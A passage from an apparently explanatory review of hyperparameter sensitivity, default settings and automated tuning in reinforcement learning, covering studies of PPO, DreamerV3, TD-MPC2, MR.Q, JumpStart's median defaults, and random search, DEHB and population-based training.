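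They also gave PPO a larger network modelled on DreamerV3's, with 20 million weights instead of one million, and it didn't work well.

### How much an algorithm depends on tuning

Sullivan and colleagues compared the variants at one setting, so their results show which variant does best there but not how much each would gain from tuning. Adkins and colleagues designed a measure of that gain and applied it to PPO with several of the same techniques. They say the earlier study did no tuning, which overlooks its Optuna search, but its published scores do all come from the default setting.

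Their measure starts by putting returns on a common scale. For each environment, they take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results from every variant and setting. A setting's score is its average return minus the 5th percentile, divided by the difference between the two percentiles. If the percentiles are 100 and 2,100, an average return of 1,600 scores 0.75.

*Hyperparameter sensitivity* is then the score with separate tuning in each environment minus the score of the best single setting:

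$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\max_h\, s(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} s(e,h)$$

where $s(e,h)$ is the score of setting $h$ in environment $e$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Here is an invented example with two settings and two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Setting B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Best setting for each task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

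Tuning for each task gives 0.85. The best fixed setting is B, with 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

An algorithm that fails with every setting has a sensitivity of zero, so low sensitivity alone doesn't make an algorithm good. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity against the tuned score. Subtracting the sensitivity from the tuned score gives the score with the best fixed setting, which is the one that matters to someone who can't tune.

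They ran each variant with 625 settings on five simulated robots from Brax, with 200 seeds for each combination. These are the changes compared with PPO without any normalisation. The last column follows from the other two:

| Variant | Tuned score | Sensitivity | Best fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages rescaled within each batch | higher | higher, by less | better |
| Advantages divided by the percentile range | higher | higher, by more | worse |
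| The same with DreamerV3's lower bound | higher | higher, by more | worse |
| Symlog on value targets | lower | perhaps slightly higher | worse |
| Observations standardised or put through symlog | hardly changed | perhaps slightly lower | unclear |

No variant clearly both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues conclude that some published improvements may come from a greater reliance on tuning. That fits the two percentile variants, which did better than plain PPO when tuned for each robot and worse with one setting for all five. It doesn't fit batch rescaling, which most PPO libraries already use. Batch rescaling is more sensitive than plain PPO, but someone with no time to tune would still be better off with it.

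Symlog on value targets did the most harm on Ant, the four-legged robot, where its reported average return is about 9, compared with 39 for plain PPO. The flaw in the coin-flip example may explain this, since this variant trains with squared error on compressed targets instead of using two-hot prediction, but nobody has tested that explanation.

Some details of the study could shift these results. The grid varies the learning rates and the entropy coefficient by factors of ten, so the best value for a robot may lie between two tested values. The study dropped settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs and averaged the rest over only the runs that didn't diverge, so a setting that diverges in 5% of runs isn't penalized for it. The pattern mostly held, though, when any one of the five robots was left out.

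### How many hyperparameters need tuning

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single hyperparameter tuned and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues' second measure, *effective hyperparameter dimensionality*, is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must be tuned separately for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Suppose full tuning gives 0.85, so the target is about 0.81. If tuning the best single hyperparameter gives 0.74 and tuning the best pair gives 0.82, the dimensionality is 2.

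The hyperparameters most worth tuning differ between variants:

| Variant | Best one to tune | Best two | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | λ | λ, entropy coefficient | λ, entropy coefficient, critic's learning rate |
| Either percentile variant | critic's learning rate | critic's learning rate, λ | critic's learning rate, λ, policy's learning rate |

With percentile scaling, the entropy coefficient drops out of the best three, as the technique intends, and the learning rates take its place. The settings listed for individual robots show the same pattern. The entropy coefficient ranges from 0.001 to 0.1 for plain PPO, but only from 0.001 to 0.01 with percentile scaling. The policy's learning rate varies by a factor of 10 in plain PPO and by a factor of 1,000 with percentile scaling, because Swimmer gets a much higher value than the others. So percentile scaling seems to reduce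 the need to tune the entropy coefficient but leave PPO with at least as much to tune overall.

### Why the results seem to conflict

DreamerV3 does well on eight benchmarks with one fixed configuration, but adding its techniques to PPO did not make PPO easier to tune. Both findings can be right because the studies varied different things.

One difference between Brax and Atari is the range of reward sizes. Average returns on the five Brax robots differ by a factor of about 70, whereas the highest possible scores on Atari games differ by a factor of millions. A technique that makes rewards comparable can greatly improve an agent on Atari but be useless or harmful on robots that a single setting already handles. Adkins and colleagues raise this possibility for symlog. The results on Atari's original rewards support it, since symlog improved performance dramatically there.

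Neither PPO study tested DreamerV3 itself, where the techniques also stabilise the world model. Sullivan and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to it, and they suspect that some of its strength comes from other sources, such as its very large network or the techniques that only a world model can use. One of those techniques, the KL cut-off, mattered most when Hafner and colleagues removed techniques from DreamerV3. However, their experiment kept the other hyperparameters at values chosen with every technique in place, so part of each drop in performance may come from a setting that no longer fits.

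The claims are also about different quantities. Hafner and colleagues show that DreamerV3 scores well with a fixed setting, but not that tuning it for each task would add little. Its sensitivity in Adkins and colleagues' sense is unknown. Measuring it the same way would be impractical, since running a grid of 625 settings on the 57 Atari games, with one seed each, would take about 750 years on one GPU. DreamerV3's poor result on Skiing suggests that some games would gain from another setting, though it's possible that no setting would help on that game.

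Rescaling also addresses only one reason the best setting changes. It doesn't adjust for how long rewards take to arrive or how many updates a data budget allows. DreamerV3 uses a compromise value for the first and a ratio set by hand for the second.

### Other agents with one setting

Like DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 learns a world model, but it plans with the model before each action. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, ran it on 104 robot tasks from four collections. It beat SAC, DreamerV3 and its own predecessor overall, even though SAC and the predecessor used settings chosen for individual tasks. One collection, MyoSuite, simulates a human hand driven by muscles. It was a real test on unseen tasks, as Minecraft was for DreamerV3, because they had run no TD-MPC2 experiments on it before the ones they report. TD-MPC2 matched or beat the other methods on nine of MyoSuite's ten tasks.

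Here too, some values change from task to task, but a rule sets them. For an episode of $T$ decisions, the discount factor is

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{5}{T}, \quad \text{kept between 0.95 and 0.995}$$

so the agent looks ahead by about a fifth of an episode. In the Control Suite, with 500 decisions per episode, this gives the usual 0.99. In Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks with 100 decisions per episode, it gives 0.95. Another rule sets the number of steps before learning starts to five episodes or 1,000 steps, whichever is more. The planner gets two extra rounds on robots with 20 or more controls. Such rules look like fixed settings in a results table, but they are a cheap form of tuning that uses knowledge of the task. They also need that knowledge: where the episode length varies or is unknown, Hansen and colleagues suggest a guess or 0.99.

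Fujimoto and colleagues designed MR.Q to gain the benefits of a world model without the extra computation of planning or generating imagined experience. It learns a compressed representation of states and actions by predicting the next state, the reward and the end of the episode, then trains an ordinary value network and policy on that representation. They ran it on 118 environments with one set of hyperparameters and ten seeds: five Gym robots, 28 Control Suite tasks with joint readings, the same 28 with camera images, and 57 Atari games. Only the part of the network that processes the observation changes between images and joint readings. MR.Q had the best average on both versions of the Control Suite and came slightly behind a specialist algorithm on Gym. On Atari it scored higher than PPO, DQN and Rainbow but lower than DreamerV3, which had 40 times as many weights.

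| Agent | Tested on | What changed between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | more than 150 tasks, 8 benchmarks | replay ratio and network size, set by hand |
| TD-MPC2 | 104 tasks, 4 collections | discount factor, warm-up and planning rounds, set by rule |
| MR.Q | 118 tasks, 4 benchmarks | the part of the network that reads observations |

The MR.Q experiments also show how a design choice can suit one benchmark and not another. Replacing MR.Q's two-hot reward prediction with squared error raised its score by 0.10 on Gym, which may be chance, and lowered it by 0.79 on Atari, where 1 is the gap between random and human play. Predicting one step ahead instead of five raised the Gym score by 0.07 and lowered the Atari score by 0.33. Someone who developed MR.Q on Gym alone would probably have made both changes. MR.Q also divides its value targets by the average size of the rewards, which is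 supposed to help a single setting work everywhere, but removing this step made no clear difference on any of the four benchmarks.

### Tests by other researchers

The outside tests of DreamerV3 come mainly from these rival teams. Hansen and colleagues found that it was sometimes numerically unstable on tasks with a simulated dog, which has 38 controls, and that it struggled to lift, pick up and stack objects. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it did worse than TD3 on Gym and didn't learn the dog and humanoid tasks at all. Fujimoto's team used 28 Control Suite tasks, combining those used by the designers of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, so at least eight were not among the 20 that DreamerV3's designers had used.

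Rivals have a reason to look for tasks where a competitor fails, and they may not run its code as well as its designers would. But two teams found the same weakness on the same kind of task, and both used the settings that Hafner and colleagues recommend. Both also confirm that DreamerV3 is strong on Atari, so its single setting seems to suit games better than robots with many joints. TD-MPC2 has the opposite limitation, since it can't yet handle discrete actions such as joystick moves. Hansen and colleagues write that no algorithm yet "truly masters *everything* out-of-the-box".

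*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds planning to MR.Q and again uses one setting for all its benchmarks. To do this, it raises the weight on predicting the next state from 1 to 20 and the number of value networks from 2 to 10. A setting that works across benchmarks for one version of an algorithm can therefore need retuning when the design changes.

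*Flying on Imagination* (2026) reports that a DreamerV3-style world model for a quadrotor drone can keep one configuration in all its environments. The study varied three network sizes and the length of the training sequences, and judged them by how well the model predicted rather than how well the drone flew. This is weak support for a fixed configuration, because MBPO's failures showed that a model's average error can fall without the policy improving.

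Researchers still commonly tune for each domain when they want a fair comparison between methods. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) shares most hyperparameters between its methods but reports that most of the methods need some tuning in each domain. It searched for hyperparameters on two tasks per domain with four seeds, then ran all five tasks with twelve new seeds.

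## Defaults built from past tuning runs

Most people who train an agent start from the *default* settings, which a paper or software library supplies for use without tuning. Libraries usually copy them from the paper that introduced the algorithm, so they suit that paper's benchmark. DreamerV3's designers used several benchmarks to find one configuration, while Omi and colleagues calculated defaults from a large record of past tuning runs.

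### What the libraries supply

Stable-Baselines3, the library whose default DQN failed on Cartpole in about 70% of runs, takes most of its DQN values from the 2015 *Nature* paper on Atari. *Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn* lists the optimiser and the learning rate as the exceptions. Some of these values are meant for long runs. For example, the target network copies the weights every 10,000 decisions, which is only five times in a run of 50,000. The library does scale the exploration schedule to the run, lowering the rate over the first 10% of training, whereas Mnih and colleagues lowered it over a fixed million frames.

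Defaults also change between versions. An older version of Stable-Baselines3 began training the network after 50,000 decisions, and the current one begins after 100, though both cite the *Nature* paper. An agent with a budget of 50,000 decisions would have learned nothing with the old default.

For PPO, Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* has the values that Schulman and colleagues used on the seven robot tasks, not the ones they used on Atari. Users who want values closer to their own environment can turn to a companion project, RL Baselines3 Zoo, which keeps a file of tuned settings for each algorithm. As RL Baselines3 Zoo's *Configuration* explains, all Atari games share one entry, while other environments have their own. Here are three of its PPO settings, from agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models:

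| Hyperparameter | Library default | Pong | Cartpole | Simulated ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00025, falling | 0.001, falling | 0.00003 |
| Steps per copy of the environment between updates | 2,048 | 128 | 32 | 512 |
| Batch size | 64 | 256 | 256 | 128 |
| Passes over the data | 10 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Clipping range | 0.2 | 0.1, falling | 0.2, falling | 0.4 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

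The settings in the Pong column are nearly the same as those Schulman and colleagues used for Atari. The starting learning rate in Hugging Face's Cartpole file is 33 times the one in its Ant file.

The Zoo is less useful for an environment that isn't on its list. Users have been able to apply a fallback entry to any environment since an April 2026 release, according to RL Baselines3 Zoo's *Changelog*, but somebody still has to choose its values. Copying values from one of the Zoo's searches can also go wrong. RL Baselines3 Zoo's *Hyperparameter Tuning* notes that the PPO search turns off the library's default network initialisation, so the same values give a different configuration in the plain library.

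Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* says of hyperparameters, "don't expect the default ones to work in every environment," and recommends a search for each new problem. In an example from Raffin's *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025), PPO with the library's defaults gets a return of about −1,000 on Pendulum after 100,000 decisions, where a good return is about −200. A two-minute search found a setting that reached −198 after 40,000 decisions, with a learning rate five times the default.

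Researchers who compare algorithms often rely on defaults too. *Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent* (2024) uses library defaults for every method on Atari, partly because searching many hyperparameters would have taken too much computing. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) uses published settings for its baselines, but searches for new ones where none exist or where the published settings did not reproduce the published performance.

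### Tuning and the ranking of algorithms

JumpStart, a study by Omi and colleagues, concerns *offline* learning, which means learning only from fixed recordings. Its ten algorithms range from behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, to methods that use the recorded rewards to improve on them. Half of the 114 datasets come from Atari and half from continuous control, meaning simulated robots and mazes. All ten algorithms ran on continuous control, and five also ran on Atari.

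Omi and colleagues ran roughly 200 trials per algorithm and dataset. In each trial, they scored the trained policy over 100 episodes in the environment where the dataset was recorded. A score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches the average return in the recording, so scores above 1 are common when the recorded policy was weak.

Tuning changed which algorithms looked best. The study also ran the original code of five algorithms on 49 datasets, with the published settings or the closest available ones. With those settings, BCQ scored higher than IQL, a newer method, but IQL was ahead after tuning. Behaviour cloning, often near the bottom of published rankings, moved to the middle on continuous control.

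The choice of datasets mattered as well. On all 57 continuous datasets, the winner was ACT, which imitates short sequences of actions. Omi and colleagues then drew thousands of random subsets and counted how often some other algorithm came first on both the interquartile mean and the average shortfall below a score of 1:

| Datasets in the benchmark | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
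| 12 | 24% |
| 15 | 21% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 25 | about 10% |

A widely cited paper on Decision Transformer, one of the ten algorithms, used 12 continuous datasets. The rates exclude cases where the winner changed on only one of the two measures. They also fall as subsets grow partly because larger subsets contain more of the full benchmark, so they probably understate how often the winner would change on a benchmark made of entirely new datasets.

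### Which hyperparameters matter

To build a good default, it helps to know which values need to be right. For each algorithm and dataset, Omi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation $\rho_h$ between each hyperparameter $h$ and the trial scores. It is 1 or −1 if the score always rises or always falls with the value, and 0 if there is no such trend. Each hyperparameter's share of the total is then

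$$s_h = \frac{|\rho_h|}{\sum_j |\rho_j|}$$

One to three hyperparameters usually dominate. The shares of the top three are well above what they would be if all hyperparameters mattered equally, but that is a weak comparison, because the three largest numbers in any list make up more than an equal share. If no hyperparameter had any effect and the correlations were pure noise, the top three would still take roughly the shares in the last column:

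| Algorithm | Hyperparameters tuned | Share of the top three | If all were equal | If all were noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT | 12 | 75% | 25% | about 50% |
| BCQ | 11 | 71% | 27% | about 50% |
| ReBRAC | 9 | 86% | 33% | about 60% |
| ACT | 6 | 89% | 50% | about 75% |

The concentration is real but milder than the equal-share comparison suggests. The measure also misses some effects. If a learning rate works best in the middle of its range and badly at both ends, the correlation can be close to zero even though the learning rate matters a lot.

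In continuous control, which hyperparameter matters most depends on the algorithm and often on the dataset. It is the discount factor for BCQ, network width for Decision Transformer, and the learning rate for ACT. But on five datasets, ACT depends most on how many of its predicted actions it carries out before predicting again.

On Atari, the learning rate ranks first for every algorithm, with a typical share of 56% for CQL, a method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low. This may be partly because the Atari datasets are more uniform than the others. They all have about 100,000 steps and come from PPO agents with the same network design.

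### Taking the median

Omi and colleagues suspected that good values lie in broad regions that overlap between environments, even if the single best value moves. If so, a value near the middle of the good ones should be a safe choice. They calculate a new default for each algorithm in three steps:

1. In each environment, keep the best 10% of trials, or about 20 out of 200.
2. Pool these trials from all the environments.
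3. Take the median of each numerical hyperparameter and the most common choice for each of the others.

For hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the default is the median of the logarithms of the tuned values, converted back to the original scale. If the two middle values are 0.0001 and 0.001, the default is 0.00032 instead of the 0.00055 that an ordinary median would give.

The CHS of Patterson and colleagues picks the setting with the best average, but that was impossible here because the searches tried different settings on each dataset. Taking the median avoids this problem, but it can produce a combination of values that no trial tested.

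They tested the method on six algorithms, using five groups of five environments. For each group, they calculated the defaults from the other environments and then ran them on the five held-out ones. They compared the results with the defaults of d3rlpy, a library for offline learning, and with full tuning:

| | Interquartile mean | Average shortfall below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Library defaults | 0.47 | 0.55 |
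| Median defaults | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The median defaults recover half of what tuning gains:

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.47}{0.93 - 0.47} = 0.5$$

The shortfall also drops by half of the possible amount, 0.14 out of 0.28. A user gets this improvement without running any trials in the new environment.

Omi and colleagues also checked the individual default values. For each held-out environment, they found the region that contained 80% of the estimated distribution of values among its best trials. Depending on the algorithm, the median defaults fell inside this region 61% to 83% of the time, the library defaults 33% to 63%, and values drawn at random from the search range 52% to 63%. The library defaults were therefore worse than random draws for at least one algorithm, so some of the improvement from 0.47 to 0.70 reflects how poor the library defaults were.

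### Why the other half is hard to get

A default configuration works well only if every important value is right at once. ReBRAC has nine tuned hyperparameters. If each independently had an 80% chance of being in a good range, all nine would be in range only 13% of the time. Many misses are harmless because most hyperparameters matter little, but a miss on the dominant one hurts performance, and which one is dominant changes between datasets.

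The median can also fall between two good values. If the best learning rates are near 0.0001 in half of the environments and near 0.01 in the other half, the median is about 0.001, which may suit none of them. The method also treats each hyperparameter separately, so it does not account for combinations, such as a high learning rate that works only with a large ε.

Research on supervised learning offers two ways to make defaults more flexible. *Learning Multiple Defaults for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) calculates several configurations for the user to try. *Meta-Learning for Symbolic Hyperparameter Defaults* (2021) uses formulas that can set values based on properties of the dataset. TD-MPC2 similarly uses a hand-designed rule to set the discount factor from episode length. Either approach might recover some of the performance lost by using fixed defaults, but having several configurations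 helps only if the user can tell which one worked best.

Checking a policy is often difficult in offline learning. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a user can test a model's predictions on held-out data, but can't test a policy this way because the recording doesn't show what would have happened under different actions. The paper considers estimates of a policy's performance from recorded data too unreliable, whereas Omi and colleagues cite earlier work in which such an estimate often ranked policies correctly. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) treats selecting a policy before deployment and selecting one afterwards as separate procedures.

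Full tuning in JumpStart avoided this difficulty by using the real environment. It ran 200 trials of 100 episodes each, or 20,000 episodes per algorithm and dataset. Someone who learns from recordings because the real system is slow or dangerous can't run that many episodes. They can't reach the score of 0.93, so the useful comparison for them is between 0.47 and 0.70.

### How far to trust the scores

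The fully tuned score is the average of the best quarter of trials on the target dataset, so lucky trials could make 0.93 too high. To check this, Omi and colleagues retrained the setting at the 95th percentile of each search with five new seeds. On continuous control, the reruns gave almost the same overall scores as the averages of the best quarter, so the inflation there seems small, though the check doesn't cover Atari.

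The score of 0.70 is more doubtful because the held-out environments may have closely resembled some of the others. The 57 continuous datasets come from only 30 families of environments. Hopper, for example, has simple, medium and expert datasets, which come from one agent after 1, 4 and 25 million training steps. Several mazes also appear twice, with the same layout and controller but different rewards. If the expert Hopper dataset was held out while the other two stayed in the pool, the median was still partly based on Hopper.

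Omi and colleagues don't say whether they kept dataset families together when they tested the defaults. They did for another part of the study, a program that recommends three algorithms for a new dataset. With every dataset from the target's family removed, the three recommendations included the best algorithm 63% of the time, compared with 47% when the program recommended the overall leaders.

Taking the same precaution with the defaults would show how much of the gain remains in a truly new environment. It would also take little compute. The original test covered 140 pairs of algorithm and environment, so one run per pair would take about 840 GPU-hours at the study's average of six hours per run, less than a thousandth of the study's total.

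### Agents that gather their own data

JumpStart's defaults are for offline algorithms, and the same method might not work as well for agents that gather their own data. A bad learning rate gives an offline agent a bad policy but doesn't change the data it learns from. An agent that gathers its own data uses the bad policy to collect poor data and then learns from it, so a bad value can do more damage. Exploration also adds hyperparameters that offline learning lacks. JumpStart didn't vary the batch size, which had some of the sharpest reversals between Atari games in Obando-Ceron and colleagues' study.

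Switching an agent from learning on recorded data to learning from its own experience can require tuning. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) examines this switch. Existing algorithms either failed to improve afterward or got much worse before improving. One remedy, the Jump-Start algorithm (unrelated to the study of the same name), worked well only when its hyperparameters were tuned for each environment and each source of recorded data.

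Some evidence suggests that medians could still help these agents. *hpo in rl*, a project page on tuning SAC, DQN and PPO, reports that many hyperparameters have broad ranges of good values. According to appliedAI's *hyperparameters in rl and how to tune them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu found that one or two hyperparameters dominated in each environment, much as in JumpStart. For PPO, the dominant ones were the learning rate on Acrobot, the clipping range on Pendulum and λ on a set of grid puzzles. But DQN's good learning rates for Cartpole and Puddle World hardly overlapped, so a median of the two could fail in both.

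The closest counterpart to JumpStart for agents that gather their own data is an earlier paper, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, varying over 50 design choices around a setting close to PPO's usual one. They varied related choices together at random to show which combinations worked well, then looked at which values were common among the best 5% of settings. This resembles the first step of the median method, but they turned the results into recommendations by hand.

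Andrychowicz and colleagues recommended a λ of 0.9, which did well on all five robots, and expected only modest gains from tuning it further. In contrast, rescaling the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d, so no single default could be right for all three. They advise users to test that option in each new environment.

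## Automated tuning

JumpStart's median defaults recovered half of the gain from full tuning, with no trials in the new environment. Recovering the rest takes trials there, which a program can choose. Some programs train agents to the end and compare them, while others change the hyperparameters of a group of agents, or of a single agent, during training. How useful these programs are for a new problem depends on details that results tables tend to omit, such as whether the data budget includes the data used for tuning, how many settings the tuning program itself has, and whether it needs more than one run.

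### Search across runs

Grid search tries every combination of listed values. With three values for each of seven hyperparameters, it takes 2,187 runs but covers only three learning rates. Random search draws a new value for every hyperparameter in each trial, so thirty trials cover thirty learning rates and thirty discount factors. This helps when one or two hyperparameters matter most and nobody knows which.

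The number of trials it needs depends on how common good settings are. If a share $p$ of the search range is good, the chance that $n$ trials include at least one good setting is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When 5% of settings are good, the chance that random search tries at least one of them is 56% with 16 trials, 81% with 32 and 96% with 64. In the maze where only two of GCIQL's 64 settings came close to its best result, 16 random trials would include at least one of those two about 40% of the time.

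*Model-based search* uses the results so far to choose the next trial. It fits a statistical model that predicts the return of untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, then tries a setting with a high predicted return or an uncertain prediction. SMAC is a common program for this. Unlike in random search, the trials can't all run at once, because each choice depends on earlier results. Median defaults make a sensible first trial.

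*Early stopping* ends weak trials before they finish training. Hyperband, a common scheme, might train 25 settings for 1/25 of the full length, the best five for a fifth of it and the best one to the end. Each stage takes as much computing as one full run, so testing all 25 settings takes as much as three full runs. DEHB repeats this cycle and creates new settings in later rounds by combining good ones from earlier rounds.

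The scheme relies on short runs ranking settings in the same order as long ones. In sweeps of PPO's hyperparameters, Eimer and colleagues found that good settings tended to learn quickly and bad ones fell behind soon after the start. But in the large Atari study, an update period of 1 was best at 100,000 decisions, while 6 did much better at 10 million. A program that dropped weak trials after 100,000 decisions would have discarded the better value. That cutoff is a hundredth of the full length, the same fraction as the shortest trials in the DEHB experiments of Eimer and colleagues.

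### Sixty-four trials against hand tuning

Eimer and colleagues tested how well such programs do against published hand-tuned settings. They tuned PPO on three Brax robots and IDAAC, a relative of PPO, on three ProcGen games. Each program had a budget of 16 or 64 runs and scored every setting on five seeds. They repeated each search three times and then trained the winning settings with ten new seeds. These are the average returns on the new seeds:

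| Environment | Published setting | DEHB, 16 runs | DEHB, 64 runs | Random search, 16 runs | Random search, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,448 | 4,288 | 4,696 | 5,165 | 669 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,904 | 4,928 | 8,039 | 3,646 | 950 |
| Humanoid | 3,235 | 3,167 | 5,205 | 753 | 325 |
| Bigfish | 6.8 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Climber | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Plunder | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 |

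In these averages, DEHB beats the published setting in four of the six environments with 64 runs and in two with 16 runs. The conclusion that automated search can generally match or beat hand tuning is based on ranks that count any method within a standard deviation of the best as tied with it. This rule favors DEHB on Plunder, where the published setting's results varied widely. Random search did much worse with the larger budget.

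The reduction in computation is also uncertain. IDAAC's designers used 810 runs for tuning, more than twelve times the larger budget if that budget was 64 runs. If 64 is instead the number of settings, each trained on five seeds, the search took 320 runs and the reduction is only about 2.5-fold. The ProcGen comparison was demanding because IDAAC's published setting differs from game to game.

Smaller experiments, each with a budget of ten full runs, tested how many hyperparameters to tune. When DEHB tuned PPO on the jointed arm Acrobot, it did equally well searching over one, three or eleven hyperparameters. With SAC on Pendulum, it did best when it tuned only the learning rate. Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning as many as possible, since they found few complex interactions between hyperparameters. That advice is safest when the budget exceeds ten runs.

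A search across runs has few settings of its own: a range for each hyperparameter, the number of trials, the number of seeds and, with early stopping, the minimum trial length. The ranges matter most, as MBPO's 441 failed runs showed. Every trial needs its own full or partial run in the environment, so the method suits simulators and is useless to someone who can train only once.

### Settings that win only on the tuning seeds

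An automated search can select settings because they suit the seeds used for tuning. Random search with 64 runs found settings for Ant that averaged 6,344 on the tuning seeds and 669 on new ones. PB2, a population-based method, found settings for Bigfish that scored 26.1 on the tuning seeds and 3.4 on new ones.

Eimer and colleagues checked whether more tuning seeds would help. On Acrobot, the agent loses a point for every step until it swings the arm up, and the episode stops after 500 steps. The table shows the average points lost, so lower is better and 500 is complete failure:

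| Seeds per setting | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

If lucky seeds caused the gap between tuning and test scores, the gap should shrink as the number of seeds grows. It roughly does for random search, but not for DEHB. Suppose every run either succeeds with a score of 79 or fails with a score of 500, where lower is better. A setting that averages 465 on new seeds then succeeds about 8% of the time and has about a four-in-a-million chance of succeeding on all five tuning seeds. Even a thousand short trials would rarely produce such a result, yet all five repeats of the search reported scores near 79. Something besides luck must have differed between tuning and testing, and the paper doesn't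 identify it.

On Pendulum, tuning on three seeds gave better results on new seeds than tuning on one or five, for all three programs. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder, but they still recommend at least five in their checklist for other researchers. They also ask researchers to report which seeds they used for tuning and which for testing, because a paper that evaluates its own method on tuning seeds and a competing method on new ones can rank the worse method first.

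### How close random search comes to SMAC

Tests of tuning programs share a weakness with tests of learning algorithms, in that each paper tends to choose its own few environments. To build a common benchmark, *ARLBench* (Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024) ran 256 hyperparameter settings of PPO, DQN and SAC, with ten seeds each, on up to 21 environments, including Atari games, Brax robots and grid puzzles. For each algorithm, it then selected the four or five environments that best predicted a setting's average rank over the full set, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.95.

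Testing one tuning program on the chosen environments, with 32 full runs and ten seeds, takes 937 GPU-hours. The same test on every environment with Stable-Baselines3 would take 8,163 GPU-hours. Even the smaller test would take more than a month on one GPU, which helps explain why good comparisons are rare.

Becktepe and colleagues then compared random search, SMAC, SMAC with Hyperband's early stopping, and population-based training, each with a budget of 32 full runs:

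- On PPO, the four were too close to separate.
- On DQN, both versions of SMAC beat random search and population-based training.
- On SAC, random search did about as well as SMAC.

In supervised learning, model-based tuning programs usually beat random search clearly. Becktepe and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning differs because of how returns vary with the settings. In their map of DQN on Cartpole, nearly identical settings can give high returns or near-failure, even after averaging over ten seeds. The returns of neighbouring settings are therefore little help to a model in predicting a setting's return there.

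Eimer and colleagues had found the opposite, with returns changing fairly smoothly as they varied a hyperparameter. But they changed one value at a time around a default, which can't reveal irregularities that appear when several values change together. DQN on Cartpole is also unusually erratic, and a single setting can fail on 70% of seeds. Both findings can be right for different algorithms and environments. In practice, random search with a few dozen trials is therefore a reasonable choice, provided the user retests the best settings on new seeds.

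### Populations that tune while they train

A search across runs produces one setting for the whole of training. The best setting may change during a run, as Mohan and colleagues found most clearly for PPO. *Population-based training* (PBT) changes hyperparameters as it goes. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe the algorithm, which trains a group of agents side by side:

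1. Give each agent its own random weights and its own setting.
2. Train all the agents for a fixed number of steps.
3. Measure each agent's return.
4. Replace the weights and setting of each weak agent with those of a strong one.
5. Change the copied hyperparameters slightly, or draw new ones at random.
6. Return to step 2 until training ends, and keep the best agent.

An invented round with four agents looks like this:

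| Agent | Learning rate | Return | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0003 | 900 | continues |
| B | 0.0001 | 700 | continues |
| C | 0.001 | 500 | continues |
| D | 0.00003 | 200 | takes A's weights and a learning rate of 0.00036 |

Agent D continues from A's progress with a learning rate 20% higher than A's, and the next round shows whether the change helped.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit of changing settings during a run with a toy problem. A program has to bring two numbers, both starting at 0.9, down to zero, and the score is $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$. One setting shrinks only the first number and the other shrinks only the second. A full run with either setting ends at a score of about 0.4. A run that switches settings partway shrinks both numbers, so it can approach the maximum score of 1.2.

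Population based training takes about as long as one training run if there are enough machines. Jaderberg and colleagues reported that it led to faster learning and higher final scores on 3D mazes, Atari and *StarCraft II*.

### Small populations and short-sighted choices

Population-based training explores by making small random changes to hyperparameters, so it depends heavily on their initial values. If a tenth of the learning-rate range works, the chance that no agent starts in that tenth is 43% with eight agents and about 0.1% with 64. Eimer and colleagues write that the original method succeeded only with populations of 64 or more.

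*PB2* replaces the random changes with a statistical model of which settings have worked, much as SMAC does, and can run with as few as four agents. In the small experiments of Eimer and colleagues, it had eight agents and 20 rounds, and only the worst agent got a new setting in each round, so a whole search tried at most 28 settings. Its results varied widely between repeats. For the larger search spaces, the setting usually changed no more than once during training, although the method is meant to produce a continuous schedule.

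BG-PBT, which extends PB2 and can also change the network's shape, did worse. Its initial search used 48 of the 64 runs in the budget, leaving 16 agents. The settings it found scored 456 on HalfCheetah, compared with 6,904 for the published settings. Eimer and colleagues had turned off its restarts to save runs, and they expect it to do much better with a larger budget.

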